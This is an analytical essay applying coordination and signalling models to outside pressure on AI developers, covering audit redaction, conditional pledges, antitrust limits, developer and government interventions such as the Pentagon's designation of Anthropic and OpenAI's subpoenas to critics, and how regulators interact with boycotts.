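Redaction weakens a report even when the company has good reasons for it. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous developer would always redact the key passage, while half of safe ones would too, to protect trade secrets. Seeing the redaction raises the estimated chance of danger to 33%. That is too inconclusive to justify much, and Anthropic's redaction of METR's most important evidence in November left outsiders in roughly this position. The assessor could help by saying whether the hidden passage supports the published conclusion, which would not reveal any secret.

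Delay can matter as much. A warning published on the day a new model is released reaches customers before they have built anything on it. Two months later, their cost of leaving, c, may have risen sharply. If OpenAI's requests for delay tended to push bad reports past a product's launch, the reports could be accurate and still change little. Brundage and colleagues also warn that developers change their systems so often that an audit's conclusions can mislead within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

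A developer that can choose an audit's scope has some of the power that Inostroza and Pavan assign to a policymaker, because it can agree to be assessed only in areas where it expects to do well. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and standard terms so that companies cannot shop for lenient auditors. They would also give boards the full report and the public a summary. But a board may do nothing about an alarming finding it learns in private, whereas customers and investors who read a published finding know that others have read it too.

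### Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

The organisations that agreed with the November statement but would not sign it might have signed if they had known that many others would. A conditional pledge addresses this problem by having each outsider promise to act if, and only if, a stated number of others make the same promise. Kickstarter works this way, charging a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding goal. So does an agreement among some American states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The agreement takes effect only when its members hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes.

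If the required number is large enough to make the developer give way, the payoffs with c = 0.4 become:

| | Enough others sign | Too few sign |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider signs | 0.6 | 0 |
| The outsider does not sign | 0 | 0 |

Without the pledge, an outsider who acted alone lost 0.4. A signatory never takes that loss, so signing is at least as good as refusing, whatever the others do. But an outsider who is sure the pledge will fail gains nothing by signing and might not bother. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract. If the pledge fails, the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who signed, which makes signing better than refusing whatever the others do.

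The organiser could also keep the names secret until there were enough signatories. An organisation afraid of losing its funding would then risk nothing by signing a pledge that failed, and would be one of many named signatories if it succeeded.

Free riding is harder to remove. If people benefit without signing, each would prefer that others sign. With a few large outsiders, the organiser can solve this by having the pledge take effect only if all of them sign. Any two of the three cloud companies from earlier could stop a developer by leaving. Each company gains 1 if the developer is stopped, and each one that leaves loses 0.4. If the pledge needs two signatures, each company hopes the other two will sign. If it needs all three, a company that refuses ends the effort and gets 0, while one that signs gets 0.6 if the others do too, so each should sign. Two departures would be enough, but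 without the requirement there might be none. Requiring everyone to sign doesn't work for millions of ChatGPT users, since someone would always refuse.

The organiser also has to guess the developer's strength. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. A pledge that takes effect at 60% succeeds half the time and is worth only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to each signatory. One that takes effect at 70% always succeeds, but more people have to sign. Signatories must also keep their word. A supplier can sign a contract with penalties, but nobody will sue a user who never cancels. QuitGPT's supporters pledged unconditionally, so the campaign did not protect users who were reluctant to leave on their own.

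People may sign a pledge on thin evidence because they lose nothing if too few others sign and it fails. Like the watchdogs deciding whether to raise a concern, they should ask what they would think of the developer if enough others had signed for the pledge to take effect.

### What the law allows

Competition law limits who can make such pledges. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements between businesses not to deal with another business. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should condemn such agreements automatically only in some circumstances, typically when the boycotters have market power or control something their target needs to compete. Cloud companies that supply a developer with computing power and also sell rival AI models come close to that description, and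 their pledge would be written proof of the agreement.

Ordinary customers have much more freedom to boycott. Black residents of a Mississippi town boycotted white merchants to seek racial equality, and in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers also had a political message, but they stood to profit. A boycott of an AI developer by worried users would resemble the first case, and a boycott by the developer's competitors would resemble the second. Most campaigns involving both groups would fall in between.

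Insurers have a partial exemption from federal competition law, but it does not cover boycotts. In 2023 Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a group of insurers that had promised to reduce the emissions connected with their business, because it feared competition claims. Other large insurers followed, and the alliance closed in 2024. Insurers would remember this when considering a joint refusal to cover a dangerous AI developer, which would be much closer cooperation than the alliance was.

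Investors face disclosure rules as well. Under American securities law, people who agree to act together on a company's shares count as one holder, and they must report publicly once they own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. The National valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.27 trillion at the first day's closing price. Ignoring the differences between classes of share, a group would need about $64 billion of shares to reach that limit, so small shareholders could organise freely, though the largest funds might not be able to. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission said in 2025 that investors who make their votes for directors conditional on a specific demand may lose the right to use the simpler form for passive holders. Texas and other states have also sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they used their shareholdings to reduce coal production,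 and a federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025.

Antitrust law does not stop outsiders from reading the same report and drawing the same conclusion. American courts do not treat parallel decisions as illegal unless there is an agreement behind them. If two cloud companies each dropped a developer after METR published an alarming finding, they would have a good defence if they had never discussed the decision with each other. A clear public report could therefore let suppliers act at the same time when a pledge between them would be too risky to sign.

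## What an intervention tells the outsiders

A developer that fears collective action can try to prevent it, and a government can try to prevent or trigger it. Suppose a developer suddenly offers its biggest customers large discounts in return for three-year contracts. The contracts make leaving more expensive, which should keep the customers in place. But the customers may also wonder why the developer is so anxious to keep them, and each may suspect that the others are wondering the same thing. What outsiders should conclude from an intervention depends on who intervened and what that party wants.

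| Who intervenes | Typical move | What it suggests about the developer's strength | What it suggests about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, defending itself | Makes leaving more expensive | It is worried but expects to hold on | Little, unless dangerous developers do it more often |
| A government with aims of its own | Blacklists the developer, or rescues it | The government thinks its move could change the outcome | Little, unless the government acts on evidence of danger |
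| A regulator that shares the outsiders' worry | Restricts a model | Little | A lot, if it rarely restricts safe developers |

A regulator's intervention is the easiest to interpret, because the regulator wants what the outsiders want and may have inspected the developer. In an invented example, outsiders see a 20% chance that a developer is dangerous, and the regulator restricts 60% of dangerous developers and 5% of safe ones. A restriction raises the outsiders' estimate to 75%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 10%. Suppose each outsider gains 1 if a dangerous developer is stopped, loses 1 if a safe one is stopped, and loses 0.1 by acting. Outsiders had no reason to act before the restriction. Afterwards they should stop any developer with a strength below 0.8, unless they decide that the regulator has made their own pressure unnecessary. If the regulator has no power to inspect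 or restrict anyone, the absence of a restriction is not evidence either way.

When a developer tries to keep its customers from leaving, outsiders learn mainly about its strength. The attempt is also evidence that the developer is dangerous if dangerous developers are more likely than safe ones to make leaving difficult. If they are twice as likely, an outsider who put the chance of danger at 20% should raise it to 33%.

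### Why only middling developers defend themselves

Angeletos and colleagues worked out what a defender's move reveals by adding a step to the game described earlier. The defender first learns its own strength, θ, and chooses whether to raise the cost of acting, c, above its ordinary level. Outsiders see c before they choose whether to act. The defender's payoff from holding on is still θ minus the share who act, but raising c now reduces its payoff whether it holds on or gives way, and a bigger raise reduces it more. Angeletos and colleagues had in mind a central bank that raises interest rates to make betting against its currency more expensive. An AI developer could charge exit fees, tie discounts to long contracts or make data hard to move.

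Suppose, as before, that c is ordinarily 0.4 and that each private estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. The developer can raise c to 0.9, but loses half the square of the increase by doing so, a formula that Lukyanov uses. For an increase of 0.5, the loss is 0.125. If c had always been 0.9, so that its level revealed nothing, the developer would give way only below 0.1, instead of below 0.6. Whether a developer survives by raising c depends on how outsiders interpret the increase, though these figures alone suggest that any developer between 0.125 and 0.6 should raise it and survive.

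In what Angeletos and colleagues call the inactive equilibrium, no developer ever raises c. Outsiders act if their estimate is below 0.62, whatever the developer does, so a raise would be wasted. Because nobody expects a raise, outsiders have no experience of what it means, and those with low estimates take it as a sign of weakness. Even if c jumps from 0.4 to 0.9, acting is still worthwhile for them if they are more than 90% sure that the developer is below 0.6 and that others will act as usual. Angeletos and colleagues checked that the equilibrium does not rely on outsiders suspecting a developer that could never have gained from the raise. Developers weaker than 0.125 could not have gained, because holding on is worth less to them than the raise costs. Nor could those above about 0.695, because they lose less than 0.125 to the outsiders who act. Those in between could have gained, and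 outsiders may reasonably suspect that this developer is one of the weaker ones.

In another equilibrium, one of the active ones, outsiders take a raise in c to 0.9 as proof that the developer intends to hold on, and none of them acts after seeing it. A developer below 0.125 still doesn't raise c, because it would lose more by doing so than it would gain by surviving. A developer above about 0.283 doesn't raise c either, because so few outsiders would act against it that it loses less by tolerating them. Only developers in between raise c, and only those below 0.125 give way.

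Outsiders who see no raise determine the upper limit. They know that the developer's θ is either below 0.125 or above 0.283. An outsider whose estimate is 0.208 also knows that θ is between 0.108 and 0.308. So θ is either between 0.108 and 0.125, where acting succeeds, or between 0.283 and 0.308, where it fails. These ranges have widths of 0.017 and 0.025, so the chance of success is 0.017 out of 0.042, or 40%, which is just enough to make acting worthwhile. Only outsiders with lower estimates act. A developer at 0.283 therefore loses 12.5% of its supporters if it does nothing, which equals the cost of the raise.

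In general, if k is the price of the raise, the developers that intervene run from θ₁ to θ₂:

θ₁ = k

θ₂ = k + σ[Ψ⁻¹(1 − ck/(1 − c)) − Ψ⁻¹(k)]

where σ and Ψ describe the outsiders' errors as before. When the errors are spread evenly, Ψ⁻¹(p) is 2p − 1, so θ₂ is 0.125 + 0.1 × (0.833 + 0.75) = 0.283.

### The policy trap

The same developer can get very different payoffs in the two equilibria. This table shows the developer's payoff after subtracting for the outsiders who act and for any raise.

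| Strength θ | Outsiders ignore a raise | Outsiders trust a raise to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Gives way, 0 | Gives way, 0 |
| 0.20 | Gives way, 0 | Raises c and nobody acts, 0.075 |
| 0.30 | Gives way, 0 | Does nothing and 4% act, 0.26 |
| 0.50 | Gives way, 0 | Does nothing and nobody acts, 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 35% act, 0.30 | Does nothing and nobody acts, 0.65 |
| 0.80 | Nobody acts, 0.80 | Nobody acts, 0.80 |

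The developer with a strength of 0.5 illustrates what Angeletos and colleagues call a policy trap. If outsiders ignore raises, it falls, and raising c would not save it. If outsiders trust raises, it survives without raising c. Outsiders know that a developer a little above 0.125 would have raised c, so when they see no raise and their estimates are near 0.5, they conclude that the developer is too strong to need one. The developer would like them to reason this way, but raising c cannot make them do so, because it is uncertain how they would interpret a raise.

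The size of the raise is part of the trap, because a raise of any size can play the same role if outsiders have come to see it as the one that matters.

| The raise that outsiders trust | Price | Developers that make it | Developers that give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.203 | Below 0.005 |
| From 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.230 | Below 0.045 |
| From 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.283 | Below 0.125 |

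A raise to 0.5 that revealed nothing would lower the threshold only from 0.6 to 0.5. Here it lowers the threshold almost to zero, so nearly all of its effect comes from how outsiders interpret it. A developer would prefer a smaller raise, but if outsiders trust only a raise to 0.9, a raise to 0.8 gains the developer nothing.

Lukyanov asked when a custom that requires a higher raise hurts the defender. With evidence as precise as in the example, a higher requirement never helps any developer. A developer of strength 0.2 keeps 0.195 if the trusted raise is to 0.5, but only 0.075 if it is to 0.9. Some strong developers do gain if the outsiders' errors are larger than (1 − c)/(2c), which is 0.75 when c is 0.4. The higher requirement can then make the absence of a raise look better, so fewer outsiders act against developers that don't need to raise. This matters very little in the example, because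 the developers that gain all have strengths above 1.3 and would survive losing every supporter.

Lukyanov also describes a "signal of fear", in which a forceful move provokes a larger attack by revealing that the defender is worried, and cites research on authoritarian governments whose heavy security measures exposed their vulnerability. In the equilibria Lukyanov solves, however, nobody acts against a defender that makes the expected move, so a move can signal fear only when it is unexpected. Angeletos and colleagues mention equilibria in which outsiders respond to an unexpected increase in the cost of attacking by acting more aggressively than if the defender had done nothing. A developer would therefore be safer with exit fees that every software company charges than with fees it introduced the week after a scandal.

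The trap requires that the raise can signal the developer's strength and that no outsider can bring the developer down alone. If the developer had to fix c before learning its own strength, the raise would reveal nothing about that strength and only one outcome would remain. If a single outsider could bring the developer down, it would not need to guess how others interpreted the raise, and with very precise evidence it would act against any developer with strength below 1. A developer facing one dominant cloud supplier is therefore in a different position from one facing thousands of customers. The outsiders need not all see exactly the same move. Angeletos and colleagues found that several equilibria remain even if each outsider sees the raise with a private error, and even if the raise only costs the defender money and does not affect the cost of acting.

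Which defenders intervene depends on how much they value survival. In the main model, stronger defenders value it more. If all defenders value it equally, the weakest ones that can still be saved intervene too, which makes intervention a clearer sign of weakness. The second case might describe founders who would lose control of their company if it gave way, and who would sacrifice almost anything to prevent that.

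### What holds whatever outsiders expect

With so many equilibria, a theory could fit almost anything. Angeletos and Pavan (2012), in *Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria*, looked for predictions that hold in every equilibrium. They ruled out, step by step, every pattern of behaviour that could not be part of an equilibrium, then asked what an observer could expect to see without knowing which equilibrium people were in.

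Weaker developers are more likely to fall, so outsiders' expectations alone cannot decide every outcome. Very weak and very strong developers do not intervene, and interventions become rare as outsiders' evidence improves. If the errors in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, only developers with strength between 0.125 and 0.127 would raise c. Expectations would still decide whether each developer between 0.125 and 0.6 falls, so an observer who saw no interventions could not conclude that interventions were irrelevant.

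Their last prediction is that a defender should want to fix its policy before learning its strength only if it expects to be strong, even though doing so can guarantee a single outcome. Suppose a developer writes high exit fees into every contract from the start, so that c is always 0.9 and it always gives up 0.125. If its strength turns out to be 0.65, it keeps 0.525, which is better than the 0.30 it gets when outsiders ignore raises. If its strength turns out to be 0.05, it falls anyway and has wasted 0.125. Weak defenders do better if they wait to set their policy, although waiting allows several equilibria.

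These predictions would be hard to test on AI companies, since outsiders can't measure θ and there have been few episodes to compare. They also depend on a stronger defender having more to gain from intervening, which is false in the example of the desperate founders.

### A protector that outsiders cannot see

A rich ally can also defend a developer, and may do so quietly. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) models a large investor who can secretly spend money to save a currency while small traders decide whether to attack it. The traders don't see the investor's choice before they make their own, so it can't be a signal to them. The investor still acts only when its private evidence suggests the currency is of middling strength, because it can't save a hopeless currency and a strong one doesn't need help.

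Traders have to guess how much protection there will be, and their guesses can be self-fulfilling. In a numerical example, Lukyanov and Yosifov prove that there are exactly three equilibria in which all traders use the same cutoff. Without the investor's help, the currency falls if its strength is below about 0.004 in the first equilibrium, 0.044 in the second and 0.081 in the third. In the first, traders expect a lot of protection and rarely attack, and the investor protects the currency over a wide range of evidence. In the third, the investor never acts. If protection is too expensive, the first two equilibria disappear.

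They chose the numbers to prove the point, not to match a real market. All three thresholds are close to zero because attacking costs 92% of the prize. But the mechanism could apply to AI. Outsiders considering a campaign against Anthropic would have to guess whether Amazon or Google would privately cover its losses, and if they all expected a rescue, few would act. A hidden opponent creates less uncertainty than a hidden backer. Lukyanov and Yosifov point out that the currency model by Corsetti and colleagues described earlier has only one equilibrium when a large trader secretly joins the attack.

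### When the government is an opponent or a rescuer

A government that wants a developer to give way improves the outsiders' chances. Angeletos and colleagues model only a defender, so what follows extends the models by analogy.

A government that withdraws 10% of the developer's support raises the threshold only from 0.60 to 0.64, the same effect as the 10% of customers in the earlier example who leave whatever others do. If the government could order firms that provide 60% of the support to leave, the threshold would rise to 0.84. It could also penalize outsiders who stay. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the effective cost of leaving from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises the threshold to 0.9. A firm that faces a penalty above 0.4 should leave even if it is sure the developer will survive.

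An opponent that knows the developer well would not attack if the developer were about to give way or could not be beaten. Its attack therefore suggests that the developer has middling strength, as the developer's own raise does. Unlike the raise, the attack encourages outsiders, because they learn that a powerful ally thinks the developer can be moved. Outsiders also learn from the developer's reply. If it refuses to give way under a serious threat, they learn that it is determined, and determination is part of θ.

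Whether a blacklisting is evidence of danger depends on the government's reasons. Suppose outsiders see a 10% chance that a developer would sabotage its customers. If the government blacklists 80% of saboteurs and 5% of other developers, a blacklisting raises the chance to 64%. If it also blacklists developers that annoy it, and so blacklists 40% of the harmless ones, the chance rises only to 18%. When firms leave because the government ordered them to, their departure provides no further evidence, and nobody should copy them on the assumption that they know something.

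A government may instead want to save the developer, but offering help can signal that the developer is in trouble. Angeletos and colleagues ask whether help from the International Monetary Fund might do harm by revealing that a country is weak enough to need it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. Critics took this as a sign that OpenAI doubted it could pay for its plans. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said the company did not want government guarantees.

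### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The clearest case of a government turning on an AI developer began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Since the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable,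 an outsider who knew of both would have suspected that the real aim was to make the company comply.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

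Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the written case for the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it. The government's conduct also suggested little fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract that "I think we are very close here." News reports cited in the order said that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

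In early March, customers could see two angry posts but not Michael's email. They had to guess how far the government would go, and they responded according to how much it could hurt them.

- Federal agencies had no choice. The Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off Claude within days.
- Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Law firms advised them to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.
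- One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a military agency.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar concerns.
- Microsoft, Google and Amazon said in early March that customers outside military work could keep using Claude through them.

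The cloud companies' decision mattered most. They also sell to the military, so Hegseth's order as written would have made them choose between the military and the developer. Their leaving would have made the case resemble the invented one in which the government controls 60% of the support, but they stayed, so it was closer to the one with 10%. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for that part of the order, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called a "secondary boycott". The most powerful part of the intervention was therefore also the least likely to survive a lawsuit.

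Some outsiders moved towards Anthropic. Claude's downloads jumped that weekend, perhaps partly in reaction to the government's posts as well as to OpenAI's contract. Investors, foundations, four technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity backed the company in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A contractor took the designation as an order, while a user who disliked the government could take it as a reason to choose Claude. This fits the idea that an intervention's effect depends on how people interpret it, but it is a weaker test of the policy trap than it seems, because contractors and users also had very different things to lose.

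OpenAI's contract gave outsiders another clue about the government's reasons. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government was willing to write OpenAI's own limits into the agreement, including bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An OpenAI official said at the same meeting that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with blog posts. If the Pentagon accepted the same limits from a competitor, the limits were not why the government considered Anthropic a risk. But if the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao was right that the contract's safeguards were weak, the two companies had not asked for the same thing.

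Anthropic's refusal was also a costly signal, because it put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million and, by the company's own estimate, billions of dollars of 2026 revenue. A company that only pretended to care about those limits would have found it easier to give in. The publicity also won Anthropic customers, though, which offset part of the sacrifice.

Going to court created a dilemma that the models leave out. To win quick protection, a company has to show that it will suffer serious harm, but Anthropic also needed to look strong to keep its other customers. It told the court that the restrictions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%. The filing helped its case, but it also gave any opponent an estimate of how much such pressure would hurt.

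### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Pentagon had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*. In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin saw no sign that Anthropic would do so.

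On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with court interference in military supplies during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reports that the majority gave weight to an incident in which an Anthropic executive alarmed the Pentagon and its contractor by raising concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had noted that Amodei assured the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection to that use.

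The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two laws set different tests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that on the majority's reading the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A customer can therefore learn almost nothing about Anthropic's intentions from the designation, even though a court upheld it. Anthropic's restrictions on how the military could use Claude were already well known.

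Contractors, by contrast, have to take the label into account whatever it means. Asianet Newsable described the effect on Anthropic as muted because Lin's order was still in force. But that order concerns only one of the two designations, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors to treat the other as an active requirement. It also warned that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions get in its way. Other AI developers that sell to the Pentagon may conclude that keeping such limits has become riskier. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that on 18 November the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case.

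By then the designation had not caused a mass departure from Anthropic, which kept its two restrictions and completed its share offering that month. More than 100 customers were worried, but they did not necessarily leave, and nobody has published how much business Anthropic lost. Lin's injunction also came within a month, before many slower-moving firms would have finished deciding. The episode shows that Anthropic could withstand the pressure it faced, but not that it could have withstood the order as Hegseth wrote it.

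### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI intervened directly against its nonprofit critics by sending them subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. It did so while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. NBC News counted at least seven groups that received subpoenas. They included Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

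Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the demand at dinnertime. He said OpenAI wanted private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about a state AI safety bill that Encode was promoting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to enter the case on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether the groups were coordinating. Encode and The Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk.

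The subpoenas raised the groups' cost of acting, c. A nonprofit with a handful of staff has to pay lawyers or find some who will work for free. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said insurers then declined to cover the group because of the subpoena. The subpoenas cost OpenAI very little, as it already had lawyers working on the Musk case. In the model, almost any developer that feels some pressure will make such a cheap move, so the subpoenas are poor evidence of how worried OpenAI was and suggest only that somebody there thought the critics were worth the trouble.

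OpenAI's demands for information from its critics are ambiguous evidence about its intentions. It might have asked about their funding because it really suspected Elon Musk of financing them, or because it wanted to frighten them. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk runs a competing AI company and had tried to buy control of OpenAI in February 2025. The demand for messages about a state bill is more revealing, because a company interested only in Musk's money would have had less use for them.

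The timing of the subpoenas fits the prediction that defenders intervene when the outcome is in doubt. In May 2025, after pressure from civic leaders and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI gave up its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general were still reviewing the revised plan when the subpoenas went out. A simpler explanation is that the Musk case had reached the stage when lawyers collect documents, and one episode isn't enough to distinguish the two.

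The subpoenas also differ from a central bank's interest rate in that OpenAI sent them to particular critics without announcing them. Calvin made the experience public on X in October, and many people read it as intimidation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become a frightening power. Achiam risked more by criticizing OpenAI than an outsider would have, so his criticism was better evidence than another campaign group's complaint.

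The campaigners kept talking, and the publicity probably brought them more attention. But a group that decided to stay quiet after seeing what happened to Encode would not have announced it, so the visible reaction makes the tactic seem to have backfired more than it did. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring to go ahead on 28 October, with conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control. They had their own legal powers and access to OpenAI, and there is no evidence that the subpoenas influenced them.

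## Whether regulation replaces outside pressure or prompts it

The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring could have sued to stop it, but the campaign groups that objected had no such power. A government with such powers may make outside pressure unnecessary, or it may give campaigners someone to appeal to. Egorov and Harstad allow for both possibilities in a model where a firm, an activist and a regulator can each act at any time.

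### Why a firm acts before the regulator does

In the case without an activist, the firm is doing something the regulator objects to. At any moment, the firm can self-regulate, which means changing its conduct permanently without an order, or the regulator can force the change. The firm would rather not change at all, but both sides prefer self-regulation to public regulation, which brings inspections and paperwork.

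In the only equilibrium, the regulator and the firm each act at an unpredictable time, with a steady chance of acting each year. If the regulator were certain to step in, the firm would self-regulate at once, so the regulator would do better to wait. But if the regulator always waited, the firm would never change.

Suppose the change is worth s a year to the regulator, enforcing it costs the regulator an extra q a year, and future gains lose value at the discount rate ρ (rho), which the 2015 version of the paper writes as r. A regulator that acts now gets s − q a year. One that waits gets nothing until the firm changes, and then s a year. If the firm changes at the rate φ (phi), waiting is worth as much as getting sφ/(φ + ρ) a year from today. The regulator is indifferent when the two are equal, so

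φ = ρ(s − q)/q

which matches the rate that Egorov and Harstad give. With ρ = 0.05 and s = 10, the firm changes at a rate of 0.2 a year if q is 2, and 0.05 a year if q is 5.

The firm must also be indifferent between self-regulating now and waiting. Suppose self-regulation costs it 6 a year and public regulation costs it 9. Waiting saves the firm 6 a year for now but risks its paying an extra 3 a year later. At a discount rate of 0.05, it is indifferent when the rate at which the regulator acts, times 3, equals 0.05 × 6, so the regulator's rate is 0.1 a year.

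| Regulator's extra cost, q | Firm's rate | Regulator's rate | Average wait for either | Chance that the regulator acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.3 years | 33% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.7 years | 67% |

The harder it is for the state to regulate, the more likely it is to end up doing so, because the firm takes advantage of the regulator's reluctance. An AI regulator with few engineers of its own might therefore face long delays from developers and then have to write the rules itself. But if the burden of regulating outweighed the benefit to the regulator, it would never act, and the firm would have no reason to fear regulation.

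### Boycotts with and without a regulator

In the next case, an activist who can boycott the firm replaces the regulator. The change would be worth 10 a year to the activist. The boycott costs the activist 4 a year and the firm 12 a year while it lasts. Launching it also does one-off damage of 240 to the firm's reputation, and the firm recovers half of that if the activist gives up.

The activist is just willing to continue if the firm's rate of giving in, times 10, equals 0.05 × 4, so the firm gives in at a rate of 0.02 a year. The same reasoning, applied to the firm's costs, means the activist gives in at a rate of 0.025 a year. At these rates, the boycott succeeds 44% of the time and lasts 22 years on average. The Shell boycott lasted two months, so the model is a better guide to what makes boycotts succeed than to how long they last. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives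 in immediately, and the Shell boycott looks more like one of those.

If the activist valued the change at 20 instead of 10, the chance of success would fall to 29%. An activist who cares more will continue even when the firm is less likely to give in, and the firm exploits this. Egorov and Harstad attribute this to the activist's inability to commit to a long boycott at the start. In one of their examples, the Rainforest Action Network campaigned from 2000 to 2004 against Citigroup's lending to loggers and miners. The group was close to giving up when Citigroup's links to the failed energy company Enron damaged the bank's reputation and gave it more reason to settle.

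With all three players in the game and q = 2, suppose that launching a boycott also costs the activist a one-off 6. The yearly rates become:

| | Before a boycott | During it | After it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm self-regulates | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Regulator imposes the change | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The boycott no longer affects how fast the firm self-regulates. The firm's rate must leave the regulator indifferent between acting and waiting, and this regulator does not care about boycotts. If it disliked them, the firm would self-regulate faster during one. The activist instead gains faster public regulation. The regulator must act faster during a boycott because otherwise nobody would find a boycott worthwhile. This argument concerns what is consistent with an equilibrium and leaves out the more obvious reason, that officials notice angry voters.

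A regulator also changes who gains from private politics, the direct dealings between firms and their critics. Without a regulator, being able to self-regulate exposes a firm to boycotts, because activists would have no reason to target a firm that could not change its conduct. With a regulator, a firm that could not self-regulate would face public regulation at once and pay 9 a year. If the firm can self-regulate, the regulator waits, which leaves the firm as well off as if it paid 6 a year from the start. The activist gets the equivalent of about 8.6 a year, instead of 10 a year immediately, because the change comes later. According to Egorov and Harstad, private politics therefore benefits activists and harms firms when no regulator is active, but benefits firms and harms activists when one is.

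They also call activism and public regulation strategic substitutes, meaning that disputes with a more active regulator have fewer boycotts. This is compatible with the finding that boycotts make regulation likelier, because that finding is about a single dispute, in which the regulator acts faster during a boycott than before it. Before a boycott, the firm is just willing to wait if the threats it faces add up to 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 a year. A regulator that acts at a rate of 0.04 contributes about 0.12 of that, and boycotts starting at a rate of 0.015 a year contribute the rest. If the regulator's rate were 0.08, the boycott rate would fall to 0.005.

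### Which disputes the state ends up settling

In a 2018 summary, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective*, Egorov and Harstad argue that boycotts suit industries such as petrol, where many similar products make switching easy and firms with thin margins cannot afford to lose customers. In less competitive industries, regulators tend to settle the dispute. The chatbot market looks more like petrol to a casual user, and more like a concentrated industry to a firm that needs the most capable model. Most ChatGPT users stayed even though they had close substitutes, so easy switching alone does not make a boycott effective.

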